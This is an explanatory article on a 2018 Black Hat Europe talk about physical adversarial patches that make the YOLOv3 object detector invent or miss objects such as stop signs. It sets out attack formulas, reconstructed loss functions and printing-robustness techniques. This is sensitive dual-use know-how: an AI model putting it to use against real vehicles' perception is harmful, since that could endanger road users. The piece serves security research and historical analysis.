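# "Perception Deception": Baidu X-Lab's 2018 Black Hat Europe talk on physical attacks against object detectors

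## The talk, its authors and the question it addressed

"Perception Deception: Physical Adversarial Attack Challenges and Tactics for DNN-Based Object Detection" was a talk at Black Hat Europe, a computer security conference in London, on 6 December 2018. It dealt with object detectors based on deep neural networks (DNNs). These programs find the objects in an image and give each one a location and a class such as "car" or "stop sign". The speakers had attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector released earlier that year. They reported that putting a specially computed printed pattern in the camera's view could make YOLOv3 report nonexistent objects or miss real ones. They presented this as a warning about self-driving cars, which rely on object detection to interpret camera images.

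Black Hat (2018) held its 17th European conference at the ExCeL centre from 3 to 6 December, with training courses followed by research talks, called the Briefings. The programme entry, Black Hat's *Perception Deception* (2018), lists four presenters for the talk, which had a 50-minute slot at 1:30 p.m. on the last day. Three of them worked at X-Lab, a security research group at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Zhenyu Zhong, a staff security scientist, had used machine learning to catch malware and spam at Microsoft and McAfee before he turned to attacks on perception models. Yunhan Jia, a senior security scientist with a doctorate from the University of Michigan, was working on the security of an autonomous vehicle platform. Tao Wei, previously an associate professor at Peking University, was X-Lab's chief security scientist. HITB's *Dr. Tao Wei*, a speaker page from another security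 conference, also describes him as the head of X-Lab.

The fourth presenter, Weilin Xu, was a doctoral student at the University of Virginia whose research had been largely on defence. One of his methods, Feature Squeezing, hardens a model by removing unnecessary input features. He worked on the attack as an intern researcher at X-Lab that summer, as he noted in *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars*, an earlier set of slides on the same work (Xu, 2018). He received his doctorate in 2019 and went on to work at Intel Labs (Intel, *Weilin Xu*).

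X-Lab worked on both AI security and more conventional system security, judging by the team slide from Zhong, Jia and colleagues' December talk, *Perception Deception*. Its open-source projects included AdvBox, a toolbox for AI security research, and MesaLock Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that guards against memory errors.

### What an object detector does, and how an attacker can mislead it

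The simplest image model is a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture. A classifier is little use to a car on its own, because a camera on the road rarely captures a picture filled by a single stop sign. A detector searches the scene, draws a rectangle called a bounding box around each object it finds, and assigns a class to each box. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) explain in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that researchers therefore score detectors on where they put the boxes as well as on the labels.

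Object detection is an early step in a self-driving car's software. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the next step, multiple object tracking, which links the boxes from successive video frames into the paths of surrounding obstacles. If a detector misses a stop sign or reports a car on an empty road, the mistake can affect every later step, although trackers tolerate some detection errors.

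An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Zhong and colleagues put a standard definition on their slides. Take an image x, made up of n pixel values between 0 and 1, a model C, and the wrong answer t that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change δ that

minimises D(x, x + δ), subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

D is a distance between the original image and the altered one, so this is a search for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. The last condition keeps the altered image valid. Which change is smallest depends on D, and the speakers covered three options. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. L0 is the number of pixels changed. L2 is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and attacks that minimise it tend to make small changes to many pixels.

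One method from the slides gives a feel for how such a search works. The fast gradient sign method makes a single step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss(x, t)).

The loss is a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to t. Its gradient ∇ shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker moves each value by a fixed amount ε in the opposite direction. No pixel value changes by more than ε, so this is an L∞ attack, and a person may notice little or nothing if ε is small.

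Computing that gradient directly requires the model itself. This is the white-box setting, which *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Hao, 2020), written for a later X-Lab talk, defines as one where the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and may have to work from the model's outputs alone. The team had white-box access to YOLOv3 because anyone could download it with its parameters, but a carmaker's private model would be harder to obtain.

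Attacks differ in where the attacker makes the change, independently of how much the attacker knows. A digital attack directly alters the pixel values of an image file or video stream, while a physical attack alters a physical object that a camera then photographs. The December talk covered digital attacks as background and showed YOLOv3's output on some of the altered images, but its own contribution was a white-box physical attack.

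### The debate over whether such attacks were practical

In the abstract, the speakers referred to an "ongoing debate" over whether anyone could, in practice, perturb a car's sensor input, such as the video stream from its camera. The doubt is understandable because a digital attacker has to get between the camera and the detector and rewrite frames as they arrive. Somebody standing by a road can't do this, and an intruder with that much control over a car's computer hardly needs an adversarial example. On a slide after their digital attacks, Zhong and colleagues asked whether an attacker could really alter the pixels of the sky, or of a tree, or any pixel in the image.

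So the team left the stream alone and altered the object in front of the camera, which they called "more practical". This attack doesn't require access to the stream, but the attacker no longer controls the pixels. A pattern on a sign reaches the detector at whatever size, angle and brightness the camera records, and the adversarial effect may not survive. Researchers had been arguing about this problem for more than a year.

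Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested this with stop signs in their July 2017 paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed real signs from a car, used three methods to compute adversarial versions against an earlier YOLO detector, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs. Two of the attacks cut that to 29% and 34%, while the fast gradient sign method reduced it only to 57%. At 1.5 metres the attacks had no useful effect, as the detector found between 27% and 33% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching such a sign would read it correctly most of the time.

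The result supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. The detector already missed 72% of clean signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack at that distance could show little further effect. More importantly, none of the three methods optimised the pattern to work at several distances, and Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could build such a pattern.

Their second paper, in October 2017, tested stop signs that another group had altered to fool classifiers from different viewpoints. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's images and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They suggested that cropping explained the difference. The other group had cut each sign out of the picture and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the variation in scale and slant. A detector has to find its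 own box and never places it quite exactly, so the pattern's position relative to the box keeps changing. Lu and colleagues argued that this variation could break the adversarial effect. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

That was a fair statement of the evidence in 2017, but the signs had targeted classifiers, and their failure against detectors is weak evidence about patterns designed for detectors from the start. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* described such patterns in July 2018, reporting that detectors ignored or mislabelled the altered objects. By December, the X-Lab team could no longer be the first to show that a physical attack on a detector was possible, but they could still explain how to carry one out against a newer detector and describe the practical obstacles.

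### From "magic tricks" to "Perception Deception"

The team had already shown the work in public four months earlier, in August 2018, at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. The security contest GeekPwn hosted a side programme there called the CAAD Village, named after its Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. According to a notice that the user LG_Cat posted on the Hak5 forum, the village was to run at the Flamingo Hotel on 10 and 11 August, with talks and demonstrations on manipulating machine learning classifiers. Xu's slides, "Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars", are dated 11 August. The catalogue entry for GeekPwn's recording, *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars*, gives the alternative title "The Vanishing Trick for Self driving Cars" and lists Xu, Jia and Zhong, but not Wei.

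It is not clear who spoke. The organiser's press release, KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018), credits Jia alone with a demonstration of "Blind Eye Magic" and describes the target as automotive radar. The mention of radar is almost certainly a mistake, because Xu's slides show a model that takes in a 416 × 416 pixel colour image and contain nothing about radar.

Most of the attack had been developed by August. The August and December slides have the same target, the same photograph of a stop sign and the same worked diagram of how YOLOv3 predicts a box. Both describe a coarse way to make the detector report a false object anywhere in the image and a precise way to make it report one at a chosen spot. Xu called this "object production" in August, and the term had changed to "object fabrication" by December. Both sets of slides also include the main techniques for keeping a pattern effective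 after it is printed and captured by a camera: a penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce, random shifts of the pattern during optimisation, and a preference for smooth patterns.

The December talk added a good deal of explanation to this core. Zhong and colleagues opened with car safety, including a slide on a car that ran into the back of a fire truck, and then introduced object detection and digital attacks. They set out a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can do, and showed how they resized and tilted a patch to fit it into a scene. Another slide presented object vanishing, the attack that hides objects of a chosen class, as a second objective. (The August talk had evidently included it in some form, given the talk's alternative title, but the text of Xu's slides covers only false objects.) The longer list of physical obstacles now included lighting, illustrated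 with a colour chart that the team had printed and photographed with an iPhone to show how far the colours shifted.

The December slides also corrected the number of bounding boxes that YOLOv3 outputs, from 3,549 to 10,647. Xu's earlier figure was the number of cells in the three grids that the detector lays over an image (13 × 13 + 26 × 26 + 52 × 52), but YOLOv3 predicts three boxes for each cell. The December slides omit Xu's slide on the optimisation, which had two tricks for keeping pixel values in range and gradients usable, so anyone who wants to reconstruct the attack needs both sets.

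### Disclaimers and surviving records

Zhong and colleagues began by saying that the talk did not target any commercial autonomous driving system and that they would not comment on weaknesses in the perception of existing systems. They said they had studied state-of-the-art detection methods, and that all their results and techniques were "proof-of-concept". Xu had made much the same points in August, and added, "Don't try to fool your neighbor's car."

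The team attacked one publicly available detector running by itself. They did not report an attack on a car or on any carmaker's software, though the opening slides on crashes could easily lead a listener to think that the demonstration concerned vehicles already on the road.

Three kinds of record of the December talk survive. The abstract is good evidence of what the speakers set out to do and how they framed it, including their promise to end by demonstrating that "with a careful setup" someone can deceive object detection. The slides, a copy of which is on Jia's website, are the best source for the method because they contain the formulas, the objectives and the list of obstacles. Their text doesn't include a success rate, the number of trials, or the distances or angles at which the patch worked.

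The third record is video. Black Hat (2018) told attendees that it would sell recordings of every briefing, and copies later reached YouTube. Let's Play Index's *Perception Deception Physical Adversarial Attack Challenges* lists one from December 2021, lasting 54 minutes and 33 seconds. Class Central's page of the same title lists the chapters of Black Hat's own upload, which follow the slides closely from the car-safety opening to the conclusions. A recording can show what the detector did in a particular demonstration, but showing how often the attack works takes repeated trials under stated conditions.

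## How YOLOv3 detects objects, and how a patch changes its output

The printed pattern works by shifting some of the numbers that YOLOv3 computes for every image. The detector was an attractive target because it was accurate and fast. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) reported in *YOLOv3* that it matched RetinaNet, a leading rival, on one standard accuracy measure while taking 51 milliseconds per image, compared with RetinaNet's 198. Zhong and colleagues put that paper's comparisons on slides titled "Pick Our Target". The model they attacked had 147 layers and 62 million parameters. It was trained on COCO, a photo collection with 80 labelled classes that include people, cars, traffic lights and stop signs.

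### From one image to 10,647 candidate boxes

YOLOv3 takes in a colour image of 416 × 416 pixels, and its layers turn the image into progressively coarser grids of features. In the coarsest grid, 13 × 13, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Redmon and Farhadi chose the 416-pixel input for the previous version, described in *YOLO9000* (2016), so that the grid would have an odd number of cells per side and therefore a single cell at the centre, because large objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph. YOLOv3 also makes predictions on a 26 × 26 grid, with cells 16 pixels wide, and on a 52 × 52 grid, with cells 8 pixels wide. The finer grids help it find smaller objects.

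The network predicts three boxes for each cell. Each box starts from an anchor box, a template with a fixed width and height, which the network then adjusts. Redmon and Farhadi obtained nine anchors by clustering the sizes of the labelled boxes in COCO, and divided them evenly among the three grids. The 13 × 13 grid has the three largest, which measure 116 × 90, 156 × 198 and 373 × 326 pixels. For every box the network outputs 85 numbers, made up of four coordinates, one objectness score and 80 class scores. The three grids together give (169 + 676 + 2,704) × 3 = 10,647 boxes.

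Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, calculated the same total for the next version, YOLOv4, which uses the same grids. They argued that such a detector in effect runs 10,647 classifiers side by side, each responding mainly to its own part of the image.

Nearly all of these boxes contain nothing of interest. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on a different attack, explains that the detector discards any box whose objectness falls below a preset threshold. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box when several cover the same object. Limberg and colleagues found that in YOLOv4, at most four cells responded strongly to any one object, and usually only one or two did.

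The objectness score estimates whether a box contains an object, and the class scores estimate what the object is, assuming there is one. In training, the target for objectness is 1 when an anchor overlaps a real object better than any other anchor does. YOLOv3 computes each class score independently, so the 80 scores need not add up to one. Redmon and Farhadi chose this so that a box could count as both "woman" and "person". To create a false stop sign, an attacker therefore needs a high objectness score and a high stop-sign score in the same box, and raising the stop-sign score does not automatically lower the score for "car".

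### Decoding a box

The network doesn't output pixel coordinates directly. It outputs four raw numbers, t_x, t_y, t_w and t_h, and Redmon and Farhadi convert them into a box. Take a cell at position (c_x, c_y), counted from zero at the top left corner, and an anchor p_w pixels wide and p_h pixels high. The box then has

its centre at (c_x + σ(t_x), c_y + σ(t_y)), measured in cells,

a width of p_w · e^(t_w) pixels, and a height of p_h · e^(t_h) pixels.

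The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The December slides illustrate this with a photograph of a stop sign and the cell (11, 2) of the 13 × 13 grid, which covers the pixels from 352 to 384 across and from 64 to 96 down. The slides give no values for the raw outputs, so this calculation assumes that t_x and t_y are both 0, t_w is −0.5, t_h is −0.25 and the anchor is 116 × 90. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the centre lies at (11.5, 2.5) in cells, or (368, 80) in pixels. The width is 116 × e^(−0.5) and the height is 90 × e^(−0.25), both about 70 pixels, so the box is roughly square, a plausible shape for a stop sign. On the slide, one prediction is labelled "stop sign 99%" and others are labelled "car 0.01%".

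Because σ is always between 0 and 1, the centre of a box can't leave its cell. Redmon and Farhadi introduced this restriction in 2016, after finding that training was unstable when any anchor could end up anywhere in the image. It also limits an attacker, because only the cells covering a particular spot, one in each grid, can produce a false object centred there. Size is much less constrained, because the exponential can scale an anchor to any positive width and height.

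### The digital attacks and the problem with them

Zhong and colleagues write in their abstract that they began with digital attacks and then adapted the approach to physical objects. They showed three known methods, one each for the L∞, L0 and L2 distances.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack introduced earlier, limits how much each pixel value can change. The original version, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), pushes the prediction away from the correct label, while the slides use the targeted version. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that would work.

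The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) instead limits the number of altered pixels, though each can change a lot. In this greedy search, the attacker uses gradients to estimate how much changing a pair of pixels would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of all the other classes. The attacker alters the most promising pair, recomputes the estimates and repeats until the label changes or the attack reaches the pixel limit.

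Carlini and Wagner's own L2 attack, which the slides call CW2, allows small changes to many pixels. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it is converted to a probability, and t is the class the attacker wants. With κ set to 0, f falls to zero once the target class scores at least as high as every other class. After that, the optimiser can reduce the objective only by making the change smaller. A larger κ pushes the optimiser towards a more confident misclassification. The constant c balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner chose it by binary search.

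All three methods were designed for classifiers, which give one set of class scores per image. YOLOv3 gives 10,647 sets, and the December slides don't show how the team combined them into a loss.

The team objected to these attacks because nobody can alter the pixels of the sky or a tree. FGSM changes pixels across the whole picture. JSMA changes few pixels, but the gradients determine which ones, and they may be scattered across the background. CW2 changes pixels nearly everywhere, often by amounts too small for a camera to capture. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

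An attacker who prints a patch can make its colours as conspicuous as they like, but can only put it on a surface they can reach. A physical attack must therefore limit where the image changes, but has much less need to limit how much the colours change.

### Placing a patch in the scene

Zhong and colleagues therefore confined the changes to a patch, and their slides use a company logo as the example surface. In 2019, Jia and colleagues described this work and another group's as placing stickers on stop signs or on the backs of cars in front.

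The patch starts as a flat, rectangular image. The team resized it and applied a perspective transformation, which turns the rectangle into the slanted four-sided shape that a flat surface presents to a camera at an angle. In symbols that the slides do not use, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ T(P),

where P is the patch, T is the resizing and warping, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 everywhere else, so the sky and the trees stay as they were.

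The slides stress that this construction is differentiable, meaning that a small change to a patch pixel causes a predictable small change in the final image. Warping usually makes each pixel of the result a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. Suppose one scene pixel is 0.7 times patch pixel a plus 0.3 times patch pixel b. If the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to that scene pixel is g, the chain rule assigns 0.7g to a and 0.3g to b. Adding up these contributions for each patch pixel gives the direction in which to change it.

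The attacker can then repeatedly warp the current patch into the scene, run YOLOv3, compute the loss, trace the gradient back through the network and the warp, and adjust the patch. This is the same calculation that trains a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch changes.

Each optimisation cycle warps the patch into the photograph, so the attacker can work on the printable artwork itself and vary its placement between cycles, as the team did to make the patch tolerate bad positioning. The attacker could instead optimise the pixels directly in the photograph and flatten them into a printable rectangle afterwards, but the patch may occupy only a few dozen pixels there, so the print would be coarse and optimised for only one viewpoint.

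### Three things to ask of a patch

The team had two objectives, fabrication and vanishing, and two versions of fabrication. The slides describe these in words but give no loss functions, so the losses below are reconstructions, based partly on formulas that three of the four speakers published the following year.

Naive fabrication means pushing more detections towards a chosen class anywhere in the image. If oᵢ is the raw objectness score of box i and sᵢ,ₜ is its raw score for class t, the simplest loss that fits the description is

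L_naive = −Σᵢ (oᵢ + sᵢ,ₜ), summed over all 10,647 boxes.

Minimising this loss raises objectness and the target class's score for every cell and anchor, without constraining the box coordinates. This is easy to program because the attacker doesn't have to choose which cell or anchor should produce the false object.

Xu nevertheless warned in August that this version "may be difficult to optimize". He gave no reason on the slide, but the detector's structure suggests two. First, a patch has little influence over most of the boxes in the sum. Limberg and colleagues found that the image regions affecting YOLOv4's objectness and class outputs were concentrated near the middle of each cell's own area, so a logo in one corner has little effect on a cell in the opposite corner. Second, the sum doesn't depend on the detection threshold. Raising the scores of thousands of boxes from 0.01% to 0.1%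 would improve the loss considerably without changing the detector's final output.

An attacker who controls the whole image can make YOLOv3 report many false objects with high confidence. *TOG* (2020) did this with a digital perturbation too faint for people to notice. A patch attacker tries to do something similar by changing only a small fraction of the pixels.

Precise fabrication means making the detector report one false object of a given size at a given place. The attacker finds the required outputs by running the decoding formulas backwards. For a 70 × 70 pixel stop sign centred at (368, 80), dividing the centre coordinates by 32 gives (11.5, 2.5), so the box belongs to cell (11, 2) on the coarsest grid, with t_x and t_y at 0. With the 116 × 90 anchor, t_w must be ln(70/116), about −0.5, and t_h must be ln(70/90), about −0.25. The patch must push the box's coordinates towards these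 values while raising its objectness and stop-sign scores.

Jia and colleagues wrote out a loss of this kind in 2019, for a later attack on the tracking step:

L_fabricate = Σᵢ [ (cxᵢ − cxₜ)² + (cyᵢ − cyₜ)² + (√wᵢ − √wₜ)² + (√hᵢ − √hₜ)² + (1 − Cᵢ)² + CE(pᵢ, t) ].

The sum covers only boxes that contain the intended centre. The squared terms for cx, cy, w and h penalise boxes with the wrong position or size. The square roots make an error matter more on a small object, so being 10 pixels too wide adds about four times as much to the loss for a 70-pixel box as for a 300-pixel one. Cᵢ is the box's confidence, and (1 − Cᵢ)² pushes it towards 1. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss that falls as the score for class t rises.

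This takes more work to specify than the naive version, but every term concerns the place where the attacker wants a result. Jia and colleagues also required the false box to overlap the patch, reasoning that a patch affects nearby predictions more easily. The December slides don't include such a rule, although the same reasoning would have applied to the team's 2018 patches.

Vanishing runs the other way. The slides define it as making a chosen class "disappear in the whole image", so the patch has to push scores down in every box that would otherwise report that class. The 2019 paper has a corresponding term:

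L_erase = Σᵢ [ Cᵢ² − CE(pᵢ, t) ].

Minimising the Cᵢ² term pushes confidence towards zero, and minimising the negative cross-entropy lowers the score for class t. The formula covers the boxes around one target, whereas a loss for the 2018 objective would have to cover the whole image. Jia and colleagues also reproduced the 2018 attack as a baseline and described its aim as erasing the target class from every frame, which fits this reading. Their description doesn't show whether the original patch lowered the class score, the objectness or both.

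Lowering either score would be enough in principle, since a detection needs both, but objectness appears to be more vulnerable. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) compared attacks on different parts of the YOLO loss, using two sets of traffic images, and found that attacks on objectness worked much better than attacks on the class or the coordinates. However, indiscriminately lowering objectness also hides objects of every other class, which is a drawback for an attacker who wants to hide only one.

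A vanishing attack must keep every box for the object below the threshold, whereas a fabrication attack needs only one box to pass it. Suppressing only the box that currently detects the stop sign may not be enough, because a neighbouring box can detect it instead. Limberg and colleagues saw this happen without any attack when they shifted the image by a few pixels and the detection moved to an adjacent cell. A moving camera constantly produces such shifts, so a vanishing patch must suppress the neighbouring candidates too.

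### Keeping the optimisation workable

Xu's August slides add two techniques from Carlini and Wagner that make the search easier. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had already identified both as reasons the CW2 attack could succeed with smaller changes than earlier methods.

The first is a change of variable. Every pixel value in the patch has to stay between 0 and 1, but an ordinary optimiser may step outside that range. Cutting the value back after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Putting the cut inside the loss causes a different problem, since a value that has gone far past the limit has a gradient of zero and may never return. Carlini and Wagner avoided both by writing each pixel value as

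P = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

and optimising w. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so P is valid whatever w is. A w of 0 gives mid-grey at 0.5, a w of 1 gives about 0.88, and a w of 3 gives about 0.998. The gradient becomes small near the ends of the range but doesn't reach zero.

The other technique is to compute the loss from logits, the raw scores before the sigmoid. Fabrication starts from probabilities near zero and vanishing from probabilities near one, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so a loss computed from the probability would give a much weaker gradient. The sigmoid's slope at probability p is p(1 − p). For the "car 0.01%" prediction on the slides, the slope is about 0.0001, which would make the gradient about 10,000 times weaker than with a loss computed from the logit. For "stop sign 99%", the slope is about 0.01, which would make it about 100 times weaker.

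Carlini and Wagner had measured a similar effect in classifiers. The average gradient of one loss based on output probabilities was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c could balance the two terms of their objective at both points.

Xu noted that the tanh form suits off-the-shelf optimisers such as Adam, which adapts its step size for each variable. Carlini and Wagner had found that Adam produced results as good as those of plain gradient descent in far fewer steps. Jia and colleagues also used Adam in 2019, changing only the pixels inside the patch and stopping once the detector produced the output they wanted.

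## How the patch was made to survive printing and a camera

The optimisation produces an image file, but the detector receives a camera's picture of a printed copy. On a slide from August 2018, Xu described the problem as "Image Sensing is not an Identity Function", meaning that capturing an image changes its pixel values. By December, Zhong and colleagues had listed five obstacles: the attacker can alter only a limited area, the patch looks different from each distance and angle, the light changes, printers and cameras distort colours, and the patch is never exactly where the calculation assumed. The team gave a remedy for each, though some remedies were much better than others.

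### Limited area and distorted colours

A patch keeps the changes within a limited area, but the attacker loses some influence over the detector. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested the earlier detector YOLOv2 on stop signs altered with either a poster covering the whole sign or a pair of rectangular stickers. Indoors, both made the detector miss the sign in about 85% of video frames. Outdoors, the poster worked in 72.5% of frames and the stickers in 63.5%. The stickers did especially badly once part of the sign had left the picture.

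A printer can't reproduce every colour in an image file, and a camera then shifts the colours that do print. The X-Lab team made a digital palette of 32 × 21 colours, printed it on a Kyocera TASKalfa 3551ci office printer and photographed the sheet from a distance with an iPhone X. The photograph showed which colours survived both printing and photographing. It presumably also supplied the list of printable colours for the non-printability score (NPS), although this isn't explicit in the slides.

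The slides credit the score to Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who used it in 2016 to print eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. Let Q be the set of printable colours, each written as red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. A patch pixel of colour p̂ has the score

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − q|, multiplied over every colour q in Q,

and the score of the patch is the sum over its pixels. Suppose Q contains only a dark grey (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2). Pure red (1, 0, 0) is about 0.85 from the grey and 0.41 from the dull red, so it scores about 0.35. The colour (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) is 0.51 from the grey but only 0.1 from the dull red, so it scores about 0.05. An exact match with either printable colour scores zero. This is the reason for multiplying the distances: a pixel needs to be close to only one printable colour, whereas a sum would pull every pixel towards the middle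 of the palette.

With 672 colours, each at a distance of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻²⁰², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Anyone using the formula has to cut the palette down to a few representative colours or work with logarithms.

NPS also solves only part of the colour problem. It steers the patch away from unprintable colours, but a printer may still print a different colour from the one requested, which Eykholt and colleagues list as a separate fault. Correcting that takes a calibration from requested colours to printed ones. Under the heading "Color Management", Zhong and colleagues showed only the score and photographs of patches printed with and without it. They gave no figures for how YOLOv3 responded to each.

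### Placement, distance and angle

Somebody who tapes a patch to a sign may place it a centimetre off or slightly crooked, which can ruin a pattern computed for one exact position. In their first trials, Eykholt and colleagues found that their patterns failed when the object moved from its original place in the image.

X-Lab's remedy was random transformation (RT). In each optimisation cycle, the team warped the patch into the scene with a new random perspective. A pattern that works in only one position does well in one cycle and badly in the next, so over many cycles the updates favour patterns that work across the whole range of perspectives. This also helps with viewing angle, because a crooked patch and an off-centre camera distort the picture in similar ways.

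Distance also destroys detail, since each camera pixel averages the light from a larger area of the patch. At half the resolution, a row of patch pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.5, 0.5, a flat grey, while a row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1 and keeps its contrast.

Total variation (TV) distinguishes the two. Eykholt and colleagues computed it by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, both down and across:

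TV(P) = Σ ( |Pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Pᵢ,ⱼ| + |Pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Pᵢ,ⱼ| ).

The first row has a TV of 3 and the second a TV of 1. Penalising TV therefore pushes the patch towards broad areas of colour that survive being shrunk. Eykholt and colleagues first used a different penalty, which left their patterns pixelated, and found that switching to TV made the attack work from further away. The attack still failed in poor light, at long range or at a sharp angle, where the camera captured only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering.

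### Changing light

The slide's remedy for glare and dim light was "Get a stable environment", which restricts the conditions of the experiment without changing the patch. An attacker at the roadside can't control the weather, so the team left this problem unsolved.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, applied random grey-scale changes during optimisation to imitate changing light, then filmed their patterns on a sunny day and a cloudy one. They also capped the saturation of each pixel because they had noticed that printers reproduce dull colours more faithfully. On the sunny day, their poster for creating a false stop sign worked well between 5 and 15 metres, but its success rate fell rapidly beyond that, which they blamed on reflections.

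### Combining the remedies

Zhong and colleagues put NPS, RT and TV into one iterative optimisation. They showed it as a diagram without a formula, but the natural reading is

minimise L(x′ₖ) + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P), with x′ₖ = (1 − Mₖ) ⊙ x + Mₖ ⊙ Tₖ(P).

Here L is the fabrication or vanishing loss, Tₖ is the random perspective for cycle k, and Mₖ is the matching mask. The optimisation works as described earlier, except that each cycle draws a new Tₖ and adds the two penalties to the loss. The penalties apply to the flat artwork, so they don't depend on the perspective.

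If the weights α and β are too low, the pattern may fool the detector on the computer but fail in print, and if they are too high, the patch will print well but won't fool the detector. The slides don't include values for either weight.

### Random transformation and EOT

Zhong and colleagues described RT plus TV as "a different approach from EOT". Expectation over transformation (EOT) was already a standard way to make physical attacks robust. The attacker chooses a distribution D of viewing conditions and looks for the patch with the lowest average loss:

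minimise E[ L(x′(T)) ], with T drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this average over every possible view, so in practice people estimate it from a sample. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), a paper on attacking the detector Faster R-CNN, describes EOT as adding random distortions in each iteration and approximating the expectation by the sample mean. With one draw per iteration, this is RT. A single draw gives a noisier gradient than a large sample, but both gradients have the same average over all possible draws.

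According to the slide, RT differs because it simulates the transformations "instead of drawing from a distribution", but a random choice always comes from some distribution, even if the programmer has only set a range of tilts. Xu, Szyller and colleagues later described EOT in much the same terms as RT in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), as a way to approximate unknown distortions with random image transformations.

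RT plus TV still differs from EOT in how much it samples and how it suppresses fine detail. *Building Towards "Invisible Cloak"*, a 2018 paper that Zhong co-wrote with Yang, Xiong and colleagues on hiding people from a small detector called Tiny YOLO, summed the loss over a fixed set of 63 rotations, none larger than three degrees. One random view per cycle would take far less computation. TV also discourages fine detail directly, so the optimiser may need fewer distant views to eliminate it. But Eykholt and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used TV together with EOT, so TV is hardly an alternative to EOT. RT plus TV looks like a version of EOT with less sampling and an added smoothness penalty.

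The range of views probably matters more than the name. Chen and colleagues didn't simulate the distortion of a sign seen at an angle, and at 60 degrees the detector recognised all three of their most robust signs as stop signs. The X-Lab team did vary the perspective, though the slides don't show by how much.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether EOT helped by digitally pasting stickers onto 50 photographs of people. Tiny YOLO still found the person in 98% of the photographs with a sticker optimised without EOT, but in only 30% with the EOT version. However, they also describe using different penalty weights for the two stickers, so EOT may not account for the whole difference.

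### What the X-Lab demonstration showed

Zhong and colleagues promised a closing demo in their abstract, but Class Central's chapter list for the recording has no separate entry for it. The list goes straight from the combined optimisation to the conclusions.

Jia and colleagues give the best written description of the sticker experiments. They say in the introduction to their 2019 paper that the experiments took place indoors and showed that the attack was feasible in the real world, but they later credit the same talk with "real-world car testing". These descriptions conflict unless the team tested a car indoors or ran further tests that the slides leave out. The indoor account fits better with the advice to get a stable environment.

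The slides give no success rate and don't compare the patch with a harmless print of the same size. It is reasonable to accept that the patch worked at least once under favourable conditions, but we don't know how often it would have worked under those conditions or less favourable ones.

### What other groups measured at the time

Other groups did publish rates. The figures below are historical, from attacks on detectors in use in 2018 and 2019.

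| Work | Detector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Poster over a stop sign, filmed from 30 feet inwards | Sign missed in 202 of 236 indoor frames (85.6%) and 156 of 215 outdoor frames (72.5%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Printed stop signs, photographed indoors from 15 positions at 5 to 40 feet | Sign missed or mislabelled in 73% to 93% of photographs with the most robust patterns |
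| Yang and colleagues | Tiny YOLO | Pattern on a laptop screen held by a person, photographed indoors | Person missed in 72% of photographs |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | Printed stickers and posters, filmed at 1 to 25 metres and up to 60 degrees off-centre | Success in up to 92.4% of frames |

These percentages are not a fair way to rank the attacks, because the detectors, distances and definitions of success all differ. Successive video frames are also nearly identical, so 236 frames provide much less evidence than 236 independent trials.

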